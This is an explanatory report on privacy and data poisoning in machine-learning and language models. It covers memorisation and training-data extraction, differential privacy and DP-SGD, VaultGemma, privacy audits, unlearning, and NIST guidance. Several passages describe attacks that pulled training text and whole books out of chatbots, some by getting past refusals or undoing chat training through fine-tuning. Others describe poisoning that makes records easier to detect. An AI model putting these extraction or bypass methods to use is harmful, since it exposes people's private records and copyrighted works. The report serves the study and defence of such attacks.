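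In the GPT-Neo models, memorised output increased with size. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) counted about 365,000 distinct memorised passages in a billion tokens of output from the model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 591,000 in the same amount from the one with 6 billion. Longer openings made much more of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* extractable. With openings of 50 tokens, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of the novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, compared with nearly 80% when the openings were 800 tokens long.

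### Text an outsider can extract

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* uses the term "discoverable memorisation" for training text that a model completes when given the true opening. Someone who has the first half of a patient's discharge note could use this method to obtain the second half. Someone without the note has to find a request that makes the model output it, and text that can be recovered this way is called extractable.

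The passages a model reproduces when given their true openings overlap only partly with those an outsider can extract without them. The same study had the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model generate several hundred billion tokens without using openings from the training data. This recovered 35% of the passages known to be discoverable, along with some that the test with true openings had missed. A discoverability test therefore gives a useful but imperfect estimate of what an outsider could obtain.

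The best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot dates from 2023. Nasr, Rando and colleagues first tried ordinary methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, and the peer-reviewed version of their research appeared later as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). Only 0.02% of the model's output was copied passages of at least 50 tokens. A related model without the same chat training produced at least 0.85%, which suggested that chat training had hidden memorised text rather than removed it.

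The researchers then found a type of request that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and sometimes output training text. For $200, they recovered 27,171 distinct passages, some containing personal information. More than 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once, which suggests that the researchers would have recovered many more with a larger budget.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team searched for matches in nine terabytes of public web text. They required 50 matching tokens because, in an earlier check, new news articles, apart from direct quotations, shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with existing datasets. The count misses any training text outside their collection.

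The researchers informed OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since blocked that attack, and 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words Forever* reported that ChatGPT began flagging such requests as a violation of its terms. Nasr and colleagues also undid the chat training by fine-tuning the model through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuning attack extracted training text in more than 23% of attempts, and they expect it to be harder to block without major changes to the service.

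### Memorised books in open-weight models

Average rates can hide heavy memorisation of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for memorisation of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that some developers had used for training. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

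The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they took 50 tokens as the opening and the next 50 as the continuation. The table shows how much of two books lies within continuations that a model would produce, when given the opening, with at least the stated probability.

| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
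| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Size alone does not explain the differences between models, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B. With a minimum probability of 0.1%, the researchers could also extract 49.1% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.8% from the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B.

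These tests require half the book to obtain the other half, so they would not be a practical way to copy a novel. But when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

A low probability for a passage can still be evidence of memorisation if the model assigns far lower probabilities to comparable new text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares four books with later books by the same authors, which Llama 3.1 could not have trained on. It counts a passage as memorised if its probability exceeds that of every passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works.

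By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. The passages with the weakest evidence of memorisation were too improbable for anyone ever to generate. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

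The 68.5% figure depends on the comparison book, and one book is not enough to establish a false-positive rate. When the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, the share fell to 55.6%, so most of the original figure does not come from borderline passages.

Short matches are much weaker evidence. In another test, the team gave OLMo 2 32B openings from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from newer pages:

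| Length of continuation | Reproduced from training data | Reproduced from newer pages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Roughly a quarter of the ten-token matches could therefore be due to predictable wording. That share could be higher if recent topics are harder to predict, because the comparison pages are newer than the training pages. Das and colleagues found the same flaw in membership tests.

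### Books from commercial systems

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloaded models lack, including training to refuse such requests and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their largest result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on each system and the cost of generating the text.

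| System | Share of the book recovered | Cost | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between systems, so the figures are not a ranking of their overall safety. Most experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and the attack failed on every system.

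Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the researchers mention no reply from xAI, which makes Grok. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of books from fine-tuned commercial models. Their headline figures include matches as short as five words, but some passages ran to more than 460 words, far too long to match by chance. They dispute OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

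Famous novels are an extreme case, because people quote and copy them all over the web. A discharge note that appears once in a pre-training corpus is much less likely to be extractable. The risk is greater if a hospital fine-tunes a model on the note many times, or if a person's contact details appear on hundreds of pages.

### Poisoning that increases leakage

An attacker who can add training data may be able to make other people's records easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies this combination of poisoning and privacy attacks.

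The hospital example shows why this can work. Suppose patients like the neighbour are nearly always readmitted. The model gives his readmission a probability of 0.95 without his record in the training data and 0.955 with it, so the forecast reveals almost nothing about whether his record was used. The attacker then uses the partner clinic's account to add a few false records that match his in every detail, except that they list the patient as having stayed well.

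A model with enough parameters can learn this as an exception and lower its forecast for exactly this combination of details, perhaps to 0.1. If the neighbour's true record is also in the data, it contradicts the false ones, and the forecast might be 0.3 instead. On the scale that LiRA uses, the difference between the forecasts with and without the true record grows from about 0.1 to 1.35. The neighbour's record has become unusual, which makes it easier to detect.

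Poisoning can also make property inference more effective. Vassilev and colleagues cite two teams that did this by adding poisoned records with the characteristic they wanted to measure. One of them, Chaudhuri and colleagues, could recover the exact share of the training data that had that characteristic.

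## What limits leakage from a trained model, and at what cost?

A membership attack succeeds because training on a person's record changes the model. Differential privacy limits how large that change can be, whatever the attacker knows, but it reduces accuracy and requires more computing power. Less demanding measures, such as deleting duplicates or filtering outputs, make particular attacks harder but give no comparable guarantee.

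### Hiding one record in noise

The clinic whose two hepatitis counts exposed its one younger patient could have added a random number to each count instead of publishing exact figures. If the probability of adding *x* is proportional to e^(−*ε*|*x*|), large values are rare. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the probability of any published result changes by at most a factor of e^*ε*. When *ε* is 1, the noise has an average size of 1, which is enough to help hide a difference of one patient.

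Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft, give the general definition. Take a procedure *M* that involves chance, such as training a model. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means the results are almost equally likely with or without the person's data. *δ* allows for rare failures, which can be total. Near and Darais point out that if *δ* is greater than 1/*n*, a procedure can pick one of *n* people, publish their data unaltered, and still satisfy the definition. A useful *δ* is therefore far smaller than 1/*n*.

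If an organisation publishes several results from the same data, it can add up their *ε* values. Ten analyses at 0.1 use up a total "privacy budget" of 1.

The guarantee covers only what one person's data adds. It does not stop anyone from applying the model's general patterns to the neighbour, inferring properties of the whole dataset or copying the model.

### What *ε* means for membership inference

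An attacker can query the finished model thousands of times and compare it with shadow models without weakening the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule, called post-processing, that a calculation that uses only the private result, and not the data behind it, is as private as the result.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be the set of finished models for which the attacker answers "member", *D* the training data with the neighbour's record and *D*′ the same data without it. The attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) for this record is then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*], and the false-positive rate (FPR) is Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]. Putting these into the definition gives:

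TPR ≤ e^*ε* × FPR + *δ*

The table applies this to an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible *δ*. The last column uses the earlier example of a town where 1% of people are members. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "member" can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^*ε*.

| *ε* | e^*ε* | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
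| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) | 97% |

At an *ε* of 8, the bound does not rule out any true-positive rate. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second bound, but it only keeps the true-positive rate below 99.97%.

### Training with DP-SGD

A developer could add noise to a finished model's parameters, but it is hard to know how much one record has affected them. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits each record's effect during training instead:

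1. The developer draws a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. The training program calculates a separate gradient *g* for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*: *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to the total for each parameter. These numbers come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *σ* × *C*.
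5. It divides the totals by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.
6. An accounting program calculates the *ε* used so far for a chosen *δ*, and training stops when the budget runs out.

The patient aged 50 who stayed six days had a gradient of −10 for age, −1.2 for length of stay and −0.2 for the constant. The gradient's length is about 10.07, so clipping with a *C* of 1 shrinks the three numbers to about −0.993, −0.119 and −0.020. Clipping alone does not hide the patient, because dividing the first number by the last still gives an age of 50. If *σ* is 1, the totals with noise added might be −0.4, 0.9 and −1.3, and the same division gives an age of about four months.

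Clipping is still necessary because, without it, one extreme record could change the total by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could hide it.

Accounting matters because training takes so many steps. If a developer simply added up the *ε* values, keeping the total to 2 over 100,000 steps would allow only 0.00002 per step, which would require enormous noise. Accounting programs calculate a much lower total for the same noise, because any given record is absent from most batches and the noise is very unlikely to hide it poorly at every step.

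### Record, document or person

The definition protects whatever differs between *D* and *D*′, and the developer chooses what that is. Near and Darais consider this choice more important in many ways than *ε*. They imagine a coffee stand where one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. Protecting single transactions would hide whether he bought one latte more or fewer, but someone who knew everyone else's purchases might still work out that he bought more than 200 rather than fewer than 30.

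| Protected unit | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One record | Whether one hospital stay was in the data | A patient with many stays |
| One document | Whether one discharge note was in the data | A fact that appears in several notes |
| One person | Whether any of a patient's records were in the data | General patterns that apply to the patient |

Suppose a patient has eight stays and the hospital trains with an *ε* of 1 per record. Each record removed multiplies the possible change by e, so the patient's own *ε* is 8. To protect patients rather than individual records, the hospital could keep at most three stays per patient and add enough noise to hide all three, but it would lose some data and accuracy. A limit that resets each month would be weaker, because it would not protect a patient who came back every month.

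Protecting people also requires knowing which data belongs to whom, which is often impossible with text. As Near and Darais note, if someone publishes an email that one person wrote about another, it is unclear whose privacy has suffered.

### How NIST tells buyers to judge a claim

NIST finalised the guidelines as Special Publication 800-226 in March 2025. It says they should help organisations assess promises such as a software vendor's claim that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The final version (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) makes the draft's language more precise and keeps its two main tools: a pyramid of the factors that determine whether a guarantee protects anyone, and a list of "privacy hazards".

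Each part of the pyramid depends on the parts below it, so a buyer has to examine all of them. The table turns the draft's advice into questions for a supplier, starting at the top.

| Part of the pyramid | What to ask | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | What are *ε* and *δ*? | A large *ε* may give no meaningful protection; guarantees with different *δ* values are not directly comparable |
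| Unit of privacy | Does the guarantee cover a person or a single event? | People who contribute many events may remain exposed |
| Algorithms, accuracy and bias | Does the product use a well-tested library? How accurate is it for small groups? | Custom code is more likely to leak; noise distorts results for small groups most |
| Query and threat models | Does the supplier publish results once or keep answering questions? Who sees the raw data? | The budget can run out; an untrustworthy data holder makes the guarantee meaningless |
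| Side channels, security and access control | Who could steal the raw data or infer it from how the system behaves? | A breach cancels the protection; response times can reveal a record |
| Data collection | Does the organisation need this data at all? | Differential privacy becomes an excuse to collect more |

Near and Darais report a consensus that an *ε* of 1 or less protects people well in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values near 20 do not always provide meaningful privacy. The draft sets no maximum because the effect of a given *ε* depends heavily on the situation.

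A supplier can also make *ε* look smaller by choosing a larger *δ*. In an example from the draft, the same algorithm with the same noise has an *ε* of 1.45 if *δ* is 10⁻² and 4.39 if *δ* is 10⁻²⁰. A buyer should therefore compare products at the same *δ*, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, a *δ* of 10⁻² is a hundred times 1/*n*.

Adding noise does not prevent every leak. An analyst who can write their own queries could write one that divides by zero only when a certain patient is in the database. The error message then reveals that the patient is in it, however much noise the system adds to its answers. A private model also does not prevent leaks from exact statistics that the hospital publishes separately from the same records.

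The central model, which is the usual arrangement, requires people to trust whoever holds the raw data. In the local model, people add noise to their own data before sending it. If 10,000 patients each do this, their combined noise is about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) the noise added once in the central model. Near and Darais therefore consider the local model useful only for very strong signals, such as Apple's counts of the most popular emojis, and note that developers rarely use it for machine learning.

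They describe the guidelines as a first step towards standards and certification. A certificate would help buyers who cannot evaluate the mathematics themselves.

### VaultGemma

DP-SGD works best with simple models and very large datasets. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe how Google tested the method's limits with a language model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from the start with differential privacy, on the 13 trillion tokens Google had used for its Gemma 2 models, and call it the largest open-weight model of its kind. No larger one seems to have appeared since, and researchers were still using VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training in September 2026.

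The guarantee is an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could therefore detect that a given sequence was in the training data at most 0.74% of the time. If the data filled about *n* = 12.7 billion sequences (13 trillion tokens divided by 1,024), *δ* is slightly above 1/*n* instead of far below it. DP-SGD adds noise at every step and never publishes a sequence unaltered, even in rare cases, so this *δ* is less alarming than it looks.

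A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers each sequence separately, including repeated copies. The team split long documents into several sequences and included some documents up to seven times. For a medical history spread over four sequences, the combined *ε* is 8, which permits almost any attack. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because Google had built it without differential privacy.

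Private training takes a lot of computation because it needs very large batches. With a *σ* of about 0.61, the random numbers for a billion parameters have a combined length of about 19,000 × *C* (0.61 times the square root of a billion). The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences could add up to at most 1,000 × *C*, so the noise would be at least about 19 times as large. The team instead used batches of about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches feasible.

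VaultGemma performs roughly as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table compares their scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of about the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
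| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap between the two Google models probably has nothing to do with privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

The researchers also tested for memorisation. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. It never did, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages. With no matches in about a million attempts, the true rate of reproduction for such passages is very probably below about 3 per million.

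### The cost in factual accuracy

Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy takes far less computing power than pre-training one that way. But Sinha and colleagues warn that it protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still reveal text it memorised in pre-training. Calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Private fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science that were too new for its pre-training data. They then asked the model to write articles with the same titles. Software split the results into single claims, and a second language model checked each claim against the real article. The table shows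 the average share of claims that passed.

| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, *ε* = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, *ε* = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private training removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, although the drop at an *ε* of 16 on AI articles was not statistically significant. Five computer science students checked some of the AI articles by hand. Among the better-scoring ones, the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary training and 32% after private training at an *ε* of 16.

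Ramesh and colleagues found that the private model, which is meant to learn little from any one passage, made up false facts instead of just leaving out rare ones. The noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A fact had to recur several times before the private model learned it, and under the stricter budgets the model did not learn it at any frequency they tested. In hospital discharge notes drafted by a model, these invented facts could be more dangerous than omissions.

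Developers who monitor only perplexity could miss the problem, because perplexity was often better in the private models. However, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had already learned about older topics.

At an *ε* of 8, a developer can lose nearly all the benefit of new data and still have a guarantee that rules out almost no membership attacks. The case for such a large *ε* depends on whether real attacks come close to the theoretical limit.

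### Auditing, and why measured leakage is lower

A privacy audit reverses the membership bound. An auditor attacks the model, measures the two error rates and calculates the smallest *ε* that could have allowed them:

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*) / FPR)

Suppose a supplier claims an *ε* of 1, and the auditor's attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The true *ε* must then be at least ln(5/0.1), or about 3.9. If the auditor ran enough trials to rule out luck, the claim is false, perhaps because of a bug in the clipping or the noise.

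However, a low result does not confirm a claimed *ε*. LiRA had a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary image classifiers, which corresponds to an *ε* of at least 4.4. This result alone would be compatible with a claimed *ε* of 8, even though those models had no differential privacy.

Measured leakage is often far below the bound for several reasons. The bound must hold for the most unusual record possible in the least favourable dataset, whereas LiRA's figure is an average over ordinary photographs. The bound also allows for an attacker who knows every other record and watches every noisy update, but a real attacker usually sees only the finished model. The attack used to measure leakage may also be weak, so someone may later find a better one.

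Auditors can get closer to the worst case by planting canaries, artificial records that are easy to detect. For the hospital, a canary might be a fictional patient with a combination of diagnoses that no real patient has. If even this record is hard to detect, real patients are probably safer.

The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models without the canary and the attack never raises a false alarm. The true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, so even an attack that detected the canary every time would only show that *ε* is at least about 5.8. Training 1,000 language models is unaffordable, but an auditor can instead create many canaries for one training run, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one, and treat each as a separate trial.

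### Deduplication and removing personal data

Text that is repeated in the training data is much easier to detect and extract. Deleting duplicates is therefore one of the easiest ways to reduce leakage, and it usually lowers accuracy only slightly because an extra copy adds no new information. Deleting them also makes a per-document privacy guarantee more meaningful, since copies no longer count as separate documents.

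A simple deduplication program compares hashes, so it finds only identical copies. If two departments file the same discharge note under different headings, the developer needs a slower search for long shared passages. Even a perfect search leaves unique records in the training data, and a hospital that trains a model with ten passes over its notes still shows it each remaining note ten times.

Removing names and addresses is another common precaution, but the remaining details can still identify people. Near and Darais describe how Latanya Sweeney matched a "de-identified" medical database with public voter records in 1997. She identified individual patients, including William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, using only their sex, postal code and date of birth. She found that the combination of these three details is unique for 87% of the US population.

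Identifying details are harder to remove from text than from a table. Software can delete a patient's name from a discharge note but leave a sentence saying she is the only woman to have played for the town's football club. Deleting every such detail could also remove the medical information the hospital wants the model to learn.

Training on synthetic records can still leak private information, because the program that generates them has to learn from real ones. Near and Darais recommend generating them with differential privacy. In their example, a coffee seller adds noise to its sales counts for each product, converts them to percentages and generates fake purchases in those proportions. This keeps the totals roughly right but loses the link between, say, a customer's age and preferred drink. To preserve that link, the seller has to count every combination of age and drink separately,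 and noise distorts those smaller counts more.

### Limiting queries and outputs

An organisation that keeps its model on its own server can control what outsiders see. The hospital could round its forecasts to the nearest 10% or give only a "yes" or "no". Rounding makes the formula harder to copy and hides many of the small differences that membership attacks use, but the simplest of these attacks needs only the predicted label.

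Query limits work better against copying the model, which can take many queries, than against membership inference. LiRA, a membership inference attack, needs hundreds of shadow models, but the attacker trains these separately and may need to query the hospital's model only once per patient. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts to get around the limits.

Output filters can stop a chatbot from reproducing long passages of its training data, but they may miss a translation or a lightly edited copy. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel from a commercial system despite its safeguards. A filter can also leak information. If it blocks only passages from the training data, an attacker can ask the chatbot to repeat a patient's note, and a refusal suggests that the note was in that data.

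None of these controls helps once someone has downloaded or stolen the model. A model trained with differential privacy keeps its guarantee even then, and its owner can allow unlimited queries without using up more of the privacy budget.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a record's influence after training, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent. Retraining the model from the beginning without the record removes that influence completely. Developers who train separate models on parts of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, have to retrain only the model that used the record, but with the same loss of accuracy.

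Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters to reverse the record's effect. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. A model may stop repeating a passage when asked directly and still produce it in response to another prompt. The only full comparison is with a model retrained without the passage, and the approximate method was meant to avoid that retraining.

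Unlearning also leaves existing copies of the old model unchanged. Someone who kept a copy can compare it with the new version, and the difference may reveal the deleted record, just as the clinic's two exact counts revealed a patient. Differential privacy with a small *ε* reduces the need for unlearning, because training without the record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model.

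### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator in federated learning see only the sum of the hospitals' updates. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, then one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose hospitals A and B each want to send 0.1, and a dishonest hospital C wants to send −5.9. A and B share the number 7, and B and C share the number 3:

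- A sends 0.1 + 7 = 7.1
- B sends 0.1 − 7 + 3 = −3.9
- C sends −5.9 − 3 = −8.9

The three messages add up to −5.7, the same total as the original updates, because the secret numbers cancel out. But the coordinator can no longer see that C's update is extreme, and it cannot take the median or reject outliers because those methods require the individual values. Secure aggregation therefore protects honest hospitals from the coordinator but also hides poisoned updates.

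Hospitals could attach cryptographic proofs that their updates lie within an agreed range. The proofs would stop C from sending −5.9, but not from sending a harmful value inside the range. They would also add computation.

Secure aggregation also does not prevent leakage from the sum or the finished model. If A and B conspire, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover C's. Adding noise to the sum through differential privacy addresses both problems. Near and Darais consider this combination a promising way to get the accuracy of the central model without trusting a central data holder, but they caution that secure computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

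### Why privacy also limits a few poisoned records

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including false ones. Let *a* be the probability that training on clean data produces a model that does what the attacker wants, such as giving a low forecast to one particular patient. With a negligible *δ*, adding one poisoned record can raise this probability to at most e^*ε* × *a*. Adding *k* records multiplies the limit *k* times:

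probability of success ≤ e^(*kε*) × *a*

The table shows the limit if *a* is 1%.

| Poisoned records | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 54.6% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 40 | 54.6% | No limit |
| 250 | No limit | No limit |

The protection weakens because the noise stays the same while the poisoned gradients add up. DP-SGD clips each gradient to length *C*, but 40 records whose gradients point in the same direction can shift the total by 40 × *C*.

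A developer would need an *ε* below about 0.018 per document to guarantee any protection against 250 poisoned documents. VaultGemma's *ε* is 2 per sequence, and the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would fill more than one sequence. A private model may resist more poison than the formula guarantees, just as measured leakage is often below its bound, but a developer can't rely on this against an attacker who keeps trying new methods. An *ε* that small would also leave the model almost unable to learn from a few dozen genuine records of a rare disease.

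## What does NIST ask organisations to do?

NIST gives its advice on data poisoning and training-data privacy in several documents rather than in a single standard. A hospital following it would use one document to name the attacks, another to decide who is responsible for the risk, and others to choose development practices and security controls. Some of these documents are still drafts, and none sets an acceptable level of risk.

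### How the documents fit together

The broadest is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which covers everything from unsafe behaviour to unfair decisions. It lists data poisoning and the theft of training data through a system's interface among common security concerns, but it gives no technical advice on either. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and assign responsibility
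- Map: work out how people will use the system and what could go wrong
- Measure: test for those risks
- Manage: decide what to do about them, and keep watch afterwards

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which relate to poisoning or leakage.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides the technical detail. Vassilev explains in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that NIST designed it for use alongside the framework. It grew out of an earlier draft (NIST, 2019), which NIST replaced in 2023. The current edition dates from March 2025, and a draft of its proposed successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The new draft's abstract closely follows that of the current edition, with "SI" in place of "AI".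 The new draft concentrates on agents, but NIST announces no change to the advice on poisoning or training-data privacy.

Other documents turn these general ideas into advice for particular groups of staff. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the framework to 12 risks of generative systems and suggests more than 200 actions. SP 800-218A (2024) adds AI practices to NIST's advice for software developers. For security departments, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025) adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general plan for protecting an organisation's computer systems. It also mentions the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in which NIST selects and adapts safeguards from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls.

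| Document | What it offers on poisoning and privacy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025) | Names for the attacks; a review of defences and their limits | Final, March 2025 |
| Proposed successor (SP 2400-102 E2026) | An added index of attacks on agents | Draft, 9 November 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) | A process for identifying, testing and handling risks | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
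| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Suggested tests for poisoning, membership inference and output of training data | Final, July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A | Checks on training data before use; protection of data and parameters | Final, July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | AI advice and priorities for each goal in the Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| COSAiS | Security controls for particular uses of AI | In development in December 2025 |

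### Who identifies the risks

Under the framework's Govern function, an organisation's leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and document who does the mapping, measuring and managing. NIST does not specify which department should do this work. For the readmission model, no single person at the hospital would know enough to do it alone. The data staff know that partner clinics can add records, the doctors know that a patient with a low forecast may not get a follow-up call, and the privacy officer knows that a privacy breach could harm former addiction patients more than most.

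Together they could turn what they know into a list of attacks, using the taxonomy's identifiers.

| What the hospital does | Attacks this allows | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on records that partner clinics enter | Targeted poisoning; backdoor | NISTAML.024; .023 |
| Takes labels from its own admissions log | Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 |
| Lets other clinics query the model | Membership inference; model extraction | NISTAML.033; .031 |
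| Downloads a language model for discharge letters | Model poisoning by the supplier | NISTAML.051 |
| Fine-tunes that model on real discharge notes | Data extraction | NISTAML.038 |

The list should also cover how often the hospital retrains. Vassilev and colleagues describe three poisoning incidents outside the laboratory, all involving systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. Someone also submitted many similar variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, and caused it to misclassify that family of programs. A hospital that retrains every night on whatever its clinics have entered gives attackers the same opportunity,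 but retraining twice a year leaves time to review the new records first.

### Which practices protect the data

SP 800-218A deals most directly with poisoned training data. It adds a practice that NIST's advice for ordinary software does not contain, which is to confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model. The practice has three parts:

- analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering
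- keep track of where the data came from, as far as anyone knows
- include adversarial examples in the training and test data, to make the model more resistant to attack

In separate tasks, NIST asks organisations to protect the data and the model's parameters from unauthorised access and changes. The hospital could do this by checking each clinic's signature, restricting which records an account can add and looking for odd patterns, such as a sudden run of kidney patients who never came back.

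But the wording is loose enough that an organisation could analyse its data for signs of poisoning with a filter that catches only crude outliers. That filter would miss the false kidney records, because each one looks plausible. NIST also wrote the document for generative AI and large general-purpose models, so the hospital would be applying it outside its intended scope, to a predictive model. The document does not cover running a model after release, which is when outsiders can query it and try membership inference.

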